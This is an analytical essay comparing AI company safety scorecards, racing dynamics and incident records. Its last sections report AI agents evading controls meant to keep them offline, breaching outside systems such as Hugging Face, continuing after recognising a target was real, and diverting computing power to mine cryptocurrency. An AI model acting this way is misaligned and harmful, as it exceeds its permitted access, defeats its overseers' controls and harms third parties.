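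Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI on AI Lab Watch is easier to explain. In the institute's July 2025 edition, OpenAI matched or beat Google DeepMind in every domain except Existential Safety, where OpenAI got an F and Google DeepMind got a D-. AI Lab Watch is almost entirely about existential safety, and Google DeepMind's largest advantages there are in planning and safety research. Someone who cares mainly about extinction could reasonably prefer Stein-Perlman's ranking. But his scores are more than a year old, and by December 2025 the institute's reviewers had given both companies a D for existential safety.

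Percentages from different scorecards are not comparable, even on the same subject. SaferAI gave Anthropic 40% for the security measures described in its framework, and gave Amazon 74% for nearly three pages of detail, down to the encryption standards. AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 3% for security. Its standard was being ready, by the time AI massively speeds up research, to protect weights and code from top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. Both of Anthropic's scores may be fair, because a company can describe its security measures very well and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

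Anthropic's first places on scorecards with very different criteria and judges give some support to the institute's ranking. But the scorecards are not independent, because they all rely heavily on what companies publish and the institute uses some of SaferAI's indicators. If Anthropic documents safety better than it practises it, all of them will tend to overrate the company.

### Credit and blame for effects on rivals

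None of the 30 indicators in the White House study concerns speeding up the race or putting pressure on competitors. One comes close to rewarding acceleration, because it gives a point for supporting research and development of frontier AI that could help with problems like climate change and early cancer detection. Such work may be very valuable, but a company could earn the point with a project that also advances the frontier.

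SaferAI's criteria reward companies for committing to halt development when safeguards fall short and for setting precise thresholds. OpenAI got credit for defining a threshold that a model would reach if, for several months running, AI helped to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The credit is for stating the threshold, regardless of how quickly OpenAI approaches it. None of the criteria that Stelling and colleagues discuss in their results measures how far a company has pushed the frontier.

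They do, however, mark companies down for tying their own safety standards to those of competitors. Meta's framework treats a model as too dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival releases a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model is no longer unique, and the restriction stops applying even though the ability is as dangerous as before. Anthropic's old policy and Google DeepMind's current one contain similar allowances, so a single careless release could lower the standard at several companies. The Frontier Model Forum defends such allowances by arguing that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to less careful competitors. That is a serious argument if the danger will exist anyway, and Stelling and colleagues themselves suggest that companies may need some way to coordinate.

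A criterion like this measures how a company plans to respond to its rivals, but not how the company affects them. A company could promise never to lower its safeguards, whatever anyone else did, and still release models so quickly that its rivals abandoned their own safeguards.

AI Lab Watch comes closest to scoring a company's influence on others, but it counts only good influence. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to publish their safety research because this could improve safety at other AI companies. Anthropic's best score, 70%, was in that category. None of the six categories deducts points for making other companies hurry. Stein-Perlman warned that his criteria were not exhaustive and that some important variables are hard to measure.

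## How can the top-ranked company have failing grades?

Strictly speaking, Anthropic has no failing grade. The Future of Life Institute uses "failing" only for an F, and Anthropic's lowest grade in July 2026 was a D+, for Existential Safety. But the reviewers clearly didn't think a D+ was good enough. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Anthropic can come first despite a failing grade because its rank depends on how badly the other companies did. The overall grade is also an average, so good grades in some domains make up for a poor one in another.

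### The grades since 2024

The table shows the overall grades from all four editions. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact letters only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
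| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
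| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

(The text of the July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+ in one place. Its table and the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary both give a C, which fits the score.)

Anthropic has ranked first in every edition. Its grade rose from a C to a C+ by July 2025, and its overall score has since stayed within a range of 0.03, even though all six of its domain grades changed between the last two editions.

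| Domain | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current Harms | C+ | B- | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance & Accountability | B- | B | C | C- |
| Information Sharing | A- | B+ | B- | B- |

Four of Anthropic's grades rose, two fell, and its total changed by 0.01. The most surprising change is in Safety Frameworks, where Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- in the same period that it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The reviewers apparently gave the framework's added detail more weight than the lost promise. They judged the framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and gave Anthropic credit for external reviews of its risk reports.

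Some of the movement may come from the panel, since two of the eight reviewers from the December edition had left by July.

### Rank and absolute grade

Seven of the eight companies that appeared in both of the last two editions scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025. Only Meta's score rose, and it climbed from sixth place to fourth. But Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because Z.ai and xAI, which had been ahead of it, fell below that. OpenAI's letter grade fell, but its rank stayed the same.

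An absolute grade avoids this problem if readers know what the letters mean. A D can mean that a company has done something related to what the reviewers are grading, but not the thing itself. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for Safety Frameworks, although neither has published one. The reviewers raised their grades a little because both have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, got an F.

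Existential Safety is similar. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic leads five of the six domains, including this one, but the panel found that even the three strongest companies had "no explicit safety strategy". Their research kept them above an F. The report's text says that no company exceeds a C- in this domain, which is true but makes the results sound slightly better than they are, since the best grade is a D+.

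Letter grades also compress very large differences. Commenting on the December 2025 edition, Russell said he wanted proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. He said companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. Even spread over ten years, a risk of one in ten is about a million times his annual standard. On the grading scale, though, a D+ is only 2.7 points below an A.

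### Working out the average

The institute rounds the overall score down to a letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. It seems to round domain scores down too. Meta's six domain grades average only 1.05, and its overall score of 1.32 is too high for the institute to have rounded each domain score to the nearest letter.

Anthropic's domain letters therefore give a minimum:

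**(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55**

The actual score is 0.11 higher because the unrounded domain scores are higher than the values assigned to their letter grades. Anthropic's D+ for Existential Safety represents a score from 1.3 to just under 1.7. Since the overall score is the average of six domains, an F in that domain would lower it by 0.22 to 0.28 points, to between 2.38 and 2.44. Anthropic would still have a C+ and rank first.

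A large improvement would count for little more than that. Suppose Anthropic published a plan for controlling superhuman AI that convinced every reviewer, and got an A in Existential Safety. Its overall score would rise to between 3.04 and 3.11, a B. A company with a zero in Existential Safety and As in the other five domains would still outrank it, with a score of 20 ÷ 6, or 3.33, a B+.

### What if the lowest grade decided?

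An index could instead set the overall grade equal to a company's lowest domain grade. Under that rule, in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The top grade would have been lower, but Anthropic would probably still have come first by a small margin, because it leads OpenAI in Existential Safety before rounding.

The case for this rule is that some failures can't be offset. In a British driving test, one dangerous mistake means a fail, however well the candidate does otherwise. Similarly, a good whistleblowing policy would do little to make up for losing control of an AI system that can overpower us. Averaging lets a company offset bad grades with good ones, and disclosure is the easiest way to do this, since publishing a document generally takes less work than solving a research problem. Anthropic's best grade is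 for Information Sharing and its worst is for Existential Safety.

There is also a good case for averaging. The institute wants to encourage a "race to the top" on safety, and an average gives every company a reason to take part. Under the lowest-grade rule, Meta's improvement would not have raised its grade, and Mistral could publish a safety framework, set up a whistleblowing channel and fix its benchmark results and still get an F. The rule would also rank companies on Existential Safety alone, the domain that depends most on contested views about future systems. An average is also easy to read and check.

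A cap might keep most of the advantages of both. For example, the overall grade could be the average, but never more than one full letter above the lowest domain grade. Such a cap would have changed little in July 2026. Anthropic would have kept its C+, and Meta would have dropped from a D+ to a D. But the imaginary company with five As and a zero would get a D instead of a B+.

Averaging can also hide weaknesses within a domain. Anthropic got a B for Governance & Accountability, and the reviewers credited the leading companies' whistleblowing policies with accessible reporting channels and some protection against retaliation. But even the leading companies scored "at or near zero" on how they investigate reports and check that the system works.

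### How the press and the companies presented the result

News outlets running the same wire story emphasized either the rank or the grade. AFP opened its report with both Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to combat "existential" threats. NDTV put Anthropic's rank at the top of its summary, while Digital Journal put the failure in its headline, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The story described all nine companies as failing on existential threats, although three got a D or D+, and it swapped the places of Z.ai and DeepSeek.

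MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic had "eclipsed its competitors", which overstates a lead of 0.38 points. Axios wrote that Anthropic came first "but received only a C+ overall". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most careful of these accounts, warning business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

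The institute has also used rank to attract attention. The headline of its press release for the July 2025 edition, Hardin (2025), *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, put the ranking before the finding that all the companies were still falling short. By December 2025 the low grades were attracting attention on their own, and Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, compared the results to a bad report card.

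A reviewer of the July 2026 edition warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise a product as safer than its alternatives when they differ little on the largest risks. The reviewer was criticizing companies that test for a narrow range of dangers, but a company could also use first place in the index this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have matching letter grades in Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. Based on the letter grades, about three-fifths of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing.

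Mistral, which came last, objected to the framework. It publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and modify them, and it told Axios that the index penalises this approach. It argued that its customers decide how the models are "fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is a risk.

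The objection has some merit. One indicator in Current Harms covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning (training a model further on new data), and a developer that publishes its weights can hardly do well on that. The index also gives little credit for the outside scrutiny that open models allow, and it barely covers the concentration of power. But a developer cannot recall published weights, so nobody can withdraw the model from a customer whose controls are poor.

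Openness does not explain why Mistral came last, however. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators in Current Harms equally, an A on fine-tuning would raise Mistral's overall score from 0.33 to about 0.40, still below DeepSeek's 0.47. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both got more than twice Mistral's score. A company with open weights can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey, but Mistral had done neither. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times".

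## How can a company with better practices raise total risk?

The careful driver added more danger by starting the street race than he removed by driving carefully. There are several ways a careful frontier developer could also add more risk than its precautions remove.

### Ways of raising risk

The most direct way is to release a more capable model before anyone else does. Rivals then know that such a model is possible and can study how it behaves. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude because of this concern. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

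A leading model also puts pressure on rivals to hurry, since they may lose customers and investors if they don't catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between parties desperate to be first would leave less time for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend) and divert resources from it. There is some experimental evidence that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe kind, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. We can't infer from a stylised game how a company's board would behave, but the result suggests that a careful leader could make its rivals less careful just by being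 ahead.

A careful company may also bring people and money into the race. A researcher who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to work on might make an exception for a company that shares her worries. Hiring her adds a skilled worker to the race if she would otherwise have become an academic, but not if she would otherwise have joined OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders were already advancing the frontier at OpenAI before they started the company. They had worked out in 2019 how predictably models improve with size, and their team then led the training of GPT-3.

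A company with better practices may also make AI development look more respectable. When people who say that AI might kill everyone build it anyway, legislators and investors may conclude that the danger isn't so serious, or that responsible people are managing it. A high safety grade could strengthen that impression. I know of no good way to measure this effect, since it depends on what legislators and investors would have believed otherwise.

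Finally, a company can use its models to build better models, and each improvement may make the next one come sooner. The relevant skills have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, and saturated the test fifteen months later.

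### Ways of lowering risk

Safety research can help everyone if rivals adopt it. If one company finds a way to make its models more honest, its competitors could do the same at little cost. But the same research can also make models more useful and therefore more profitable. Anthropic acknowledges that people dispute whether one such method, training models on human feedback, "really" was safety research, but says it was, because later safety techniques built on it.

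Rivals may also copy a company's rules. TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of the co-founders' views, describes a "race to the top" in which customers prefer models that are hard to misuse, so competitors have to match Anthropic's standards. It adds that other developers have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which is true, but many of them promised to do so at the Seoul summit, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. A clearer case came in September 2026, when Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we will do the same", though so far this is only a promise. Copying can also lower standards, as one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought it had when Anthropic weakened its pause commitment.

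A frontier developer's support for regulation may be unusually persuasive, because the developer knows the technology and would have to obey the rules. That support lowers risk only if it changes what governments do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei called for regulation in the same September essay, and that President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about the technology "a hoax".

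The remaining benefit, and the one frontier developers stress most, is that a careful company may reach dangerous capabilities before a careless one. This helps a great deal if most of the danger comes from the first such system, or if its owner can use it to protect against later ones. It helps much less if five companies develop such systems within a few months of each other, because the careless companies will then have them too.

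### A model of the trade-off

A simple calculation shows how these effects could balance. Suppose that without company A, dangerous AI arrives later and carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. With A, it arrives sooner. Call the chance of catastrophe in this faster race *r*, before allowing for A's own care. A gets there first half the time, and when it does, its care halves the risk. Then:

**total risk = (½ × ½r) + (½ × r) = 0.75r**

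If *r* is 12%, total risk is 9%, and A has made the world safer by one percentage point. If *r* is 14%, total risk is 10.5%, and A has made the world more dangerous by half a percentage point. A's practice score is the same whether *r* is above or below the break-even value, which is 10% ÷ 0.75, or about 13.3%.

The result depends most obviously on *r*, which reflects the lost time, the rivals' haste, and any good influence A has on them. If rivals copy A's safeguards, *r* could be below 10%, and A would then lower the risk even without winning. Nobody can currently estimate *r* precisely enough to tell 12% from 14%.

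The other two numbers are guesses as well. The next table shows what happens if we change them.

| Chance that A is first | Reduction in risk from A's care | Total risk | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.75r | 13.3% |
| 25% | 50% | 0.875r | 11.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.875r | 11.4% |
| 75% | 50% | 0.625r | 16% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.5r | 20% |

Even with perfect care, A would make the world more dangerous if its presence more than doubled the baseline risk. If its care removes only a quarter of the risk, an *r* of 12% is enough for A to do so.

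The calculation also treats the numbers as independent, which they probably aren't. A company that wants to be first more often has to move faster, and its rivals will notice. If A raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75% but this pushes *r* from 12% to 15%, total risk rises from 9% to about 9.4%. A may also have to become less careful to keep up.

I have also assumed that only the first dangerous system matters. If later systems are dangerous too, A's care protects us less than the formula implies. The 10% has to include whatever A's staff and investors would have done without A.

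### Why racing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how competition affects the care that developers take. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

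A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so it loses ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). The result is:

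**risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)**

When μ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 75% with four and 80% with five. Adding a fifth team makes disaster more likely even though that team is no less careful than the others.

This supports the worry about new entrants, but the model doesn't include a careful entrant. All the teams share the same enmity, and in this version they all choose the same safety level. If one of five teams chose full safety while the others stayed at 0.2, it could win only with a capability lead of more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Being careful therefore reduces a team's chance of winning, whereas in the 0.75r calculation A can be careful without reducing its chance. The model also leaves out time, so we can't use it to assess the harm from AI arriving sooner.

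An extra team can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ = 5, where capability matters much more than cutting corners.

Enmity, by contrast, never lowers the risk. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero if nobody knows anyone's capability. A company that joins the race because it thinks a rival must not win has a motive to cut its own precautions if it would dread the rival's success even with a safe AI. Merely expecting the rival to be careless isn't enmity in the model's sense.

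Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that risk is lowest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. With two teams and μ and *e* both at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if everyone's capability is public. Frontier developers are closer to the public case, because they can measure themselves against each other's models on the day of release. Safety indices reward openness, but mostly about safeguards rather than capabilities.

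### When safer technology invites more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a reason why a careful company's research might not make up for the pressure it puts on others. (Trager is also one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.) In the paper's model, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, and their knowledge of it grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker and safer version, or deploy a more capable one that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

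Making the capable version safer has two effects. It reduces the danger from that version, but it also makes states more willing to use it. This second effect is called risk compensation. For example, suppose the capable version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the weaker version has a 2% chance. Everyone chooses the weaker one because 20% is too much. Researchers then get the 20% down to 8%, and a state decides that this is worth the risk. The danger has gone up from 2% to 8% because of successful safety research. If the researchers had got it down to 1%, the switch would have made everyone safer. (The numbers are mine.)

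Risk compensation is weaker between bitter rivals, since they are willing to use a dangerous technology before it gets safer. Safety research therefore starts to reduce total risk at a lower level of safety when enmity is high. This is a point in favour of Anthropic's research, because better safeguards should mostly help if its competitors are going to deploy powerful systems anyway. But better safeguards might lead competitors to deploy systems they are holding back as too dangerous.

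*Safety Not Guaranteed* also considers the side that is behind. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or that has little capability, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard that is both hostile and nearly as capable as the leader will cut corners for a chance to win. AI companies look more like the second case, at least in capability. In March 2026, only 22 points separated first-place Anthropic (1,503) from fourth-place OpenAI (1,481) on the Arena leaderboard, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On a chess-style rating scale, that gap means users would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time.

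Someone has to be behind in any race, though, so the result counts against a careful leader only if its lead leaves a more reckless company close enough to catch up, or makes the others more desperate. Companies are also easier to restrain than states, because a government can regulate all the companies in its territory at once.

### Anthropic's argument for being at the frontier

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic gave several reasons for working on the most capable models. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods hold up as models grow. If future models are very dangerous, researchers may also need large models to prove it. The company conceded that this creates a difficult trade-off, since research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous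 technology.

It also said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities.

Anthropic has since become one of the companies with the most capable models. It led Arena in March 2026, and in November it took first place on another measure of general ability, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The 2023 statement was about publishing research and never ruled out leading products, so this doesn't strictly break it. But Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 because it was too far ahead of what the public had, and that reason seems to apply to any model that advances the frontier.

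Anthropic's own figures also show AI doing more of the work of building AI. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Anthropic used a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where the AI does large chunks under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the measurement on internal records such as Slack messages.

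The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how fast the work gets done, because the parts that people still do can delay the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic had already found that human code review had become the bottleneck.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimated how fast Anthropic was developing AI, using internal data and access to staff that the company provided. In November it concluded that the pace was about twice that of a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)), with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports, and thought that growth in computing power didn't explain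 the change. It warned that its index uses easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

These findings compare Anthropic with its own past. They don't show how fast the industry would be moving without Anthropic, and a rival that uses its own models in the same way may have sped up just as much.

Anthropic's September figures also covered its safeguards. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any time, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. In August, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. About 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week, though Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power. A practice grade would count the monitoring in Anthropic's favor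 but would not reflect the growth in automated research.

Anthropic's main reply, as The State of AI summarises it, is that it declined to promise to stop on its own because doing so would change which company leads and little else. The narrow gaps on Arena support this, because three other companies could take the lead almost at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds further support by citing a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the gaps may be narrow because these companies have spent years chasing each other, and a snapshot of the leaderboard can't show whether that is the reason.

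### The critics' replies

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, objects in his notes on the 2023 essay that it barely discusses incentives. He argues that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so if the company claimed it would resist, it needed to explain that claim at length. He also found nothing on how Anthropic's actions would affect other developers, or on why they would take notice of its safety research. The releases since then suggest he was right about incentives, although the copied promise on evaluators suggests rivals do sometimes take notice.

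I think the argument for frontier research is also narrow. It shows that safety researchers need access to very capable models, but not that their employer has to sell those models, let alone be first. Anthropic did safety research on an unreleased model in 2022. Its best answer is presumably that it needs customers to cover the high cost of training frontier models, but then the need for revenue becomes one of the pressures Matuschak described.

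The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing, but they didn't say that either company had sped up the race. A reviewer could believe the accusation and still agree with Anthropic that others would race anyway.

Some of the reviewers' other remarks bear more directly on how much Anthropic's care reduces risk. One reviewer doubted that studying a model's internal workings, a large part of Anthropic's research, could be a main safety strategy, because "detection is not prevention". Anyone who agrees should assume that A's care removes less than half of the risk. Reviewers also criticised developers' frameworks for allowing weaker precautions when competitors are careless. A careful company's precautions may therefore weaken just when the race gets worse, and its care would reduce risk by less as *r* grows.

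### What evidence would decide between them

The best evidence on whether Claude launches put pressure on rivals would be the rivals' own records. Emails or testimony showing that OpenAI or Google had brought a release forward or shortened its safety tests because of a Claude launch would strongly support the critics, while schedules fixed long before the launch would support Anthropic. Public release dates are much weaker evidence, because companies responding to the same new chips and ideas will release similar models at similar times anyway.

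Repeating METR's analysis at other developers would also help. If OpenAI and Google doubled their pace too, through methods they developed themselves, Anthropic's absence would probably have made less difference than if they had been following its lead.

To assess the benefits, we would want to know which of Anthropic's safety results needed a frontier model, and which ones its rivals now use in their products. We would also want to know whether rivals adopted a safeguard and then released something they had previously thought too dangerous, which would be risk compensation. Anthropic's willingness to give up revenue for safety also matters, especially if it has delayed models for longer than its competitors did in similar circumstances. New recruits could say where they would have worked otherwise, though people's answers to that question aren't very reliable.

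Much of this evidence is inside the companies, and publishing it has drawbacks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version of its report, so METR asked readers to rely on its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

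## Do better-graded companies have fewer serious incidents?

Nobody appears to have published a study testing whether AI safety index scores predict later harm. Scorecards partly agree with each other, but their rankings could match and still fail to predict harm.

The companies at the top of the Future of Life Institute's index had several of 2026's most serious known incidents, while the company at the bottom had hardly any. This comparison is only a rough check on the grades, because the top companies also tend to have more capable models and more users, and to be more open about their failures. Each of these raises the number of incidents we hear about.

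### Breaches that came to light after the grading

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its reviewers did not know about several security breaches that became public over the summer. All the breaches described here happened during tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, and its agents had also reached other outsiders'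 systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May and blamed it as much on a failure of alignment as on a failure of security.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised in all four runs of this case that the system was real, but carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems. In the third, an unreleased model stopped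 once it concluded that its target was real.

Opus 4.7 is also the model whose testing had earned Anthropic its C+ in Risk Assessment, a grade that no company beat.

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because its models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic is assessing its own incidents, and the open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing an outside review with METR.

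The third set of incidents occurred in late July, when the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 19 in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the challenge involved seven models, so the other five took none. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The attempts failed, and the testers know of no real-world harm, according to a passage from their technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

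These runs come closest to a controlled comparison because one outside body gave similar tasks to several models. A model from the top-ranked company did worst, but this is weak evidence against the grades. A company's grade partly reflects safeguards like the filters that the testers had switched off, and a model that is better at attacking systems has more ways to misbehave on such a task.

The index's written findings gave better warning of one serious incident than its letter grades did. The Future of Life Institute named OpenAI the leader in Risk Assessment, but it also warned that companies rarely examine the risks of using models internally, and it advised OpenAI to assess those risks before broad internal use rather than after. Weeks later, an internal OpenAI model was behind the Hugging Face breach.

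### Harms that fit the grades, and harms that don't

The Future of Life Institute also listed incidents that were public by June. Many are allegations, and the table gives their status at that time. It lists the companies in order of overall score.

| Company | Current Harms grade | Main incidents listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Use of Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets; reported, unproven link to the Minab school strike |
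| OpenAI | C | Lawsuits over a suicide and a fatal overdose; reported use of ChatGPT by people who went on to kill |
| Google DeepMind | C | Lawsuits over suicides, involving Character.AI's chatbots and Google's Gemini |
| Meta | D- | Alleged approval of romantic and sexual chatbots for minors; $375 million verdict over child safety on its platforms |
| Z.ai | C- | Collection of more user data than users had authorised |
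| Alibaba Cloud | C- | A model in training that diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency |
| xAI | F | Mass production of sexualised images, some of them of children |
| DeepSeek | D- | An unsecured database exposing over a million records |
| Mistral | F | Theft of the company's source code |

xAI's record fits its F. Researchers estimated that its Grok chatbot made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. The company first blamed its users, then announced restrictions, and later investigations found gaps in those. But the reviewers knew all this when they graded xAI, so the F describes the scandal and doesn't predict it. The December 2025 edition, published shortly before the scandal broke in January, is a better test. xAI's D in that edition was low, but four of the other seven companies ranked below it.

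Other harms match the grades less closely. Every death on the institute's list involves one of the three best-graded companies, though the companies' responsibility is mostly in dispute. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI deliberately removed safety protocols in the months before his death. A Texas couple blame ChatGPT's advice for their 19-year-old son's fatal overdose. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since replaced the version he used.

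An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account. Twelve employees had reportedly seen an imminent risk and recommended telling the police, but the company did not. Its chief executive later apologised, and OpenAI loosened its rules on when to contact the police. The criticism concerns how the company decides when to contact the police, a practice that an index could grade.

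Google's cases also show that it can be unclear which company an incident should count against. Character.AI and Google settled five lawsuits against them in 2026. One suit claimed that Google was effectively a co-creator of the chatbots because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Another suit concerns Google's own chatbot, Gemini, which Google says referred the user to a crisis hotline many times.

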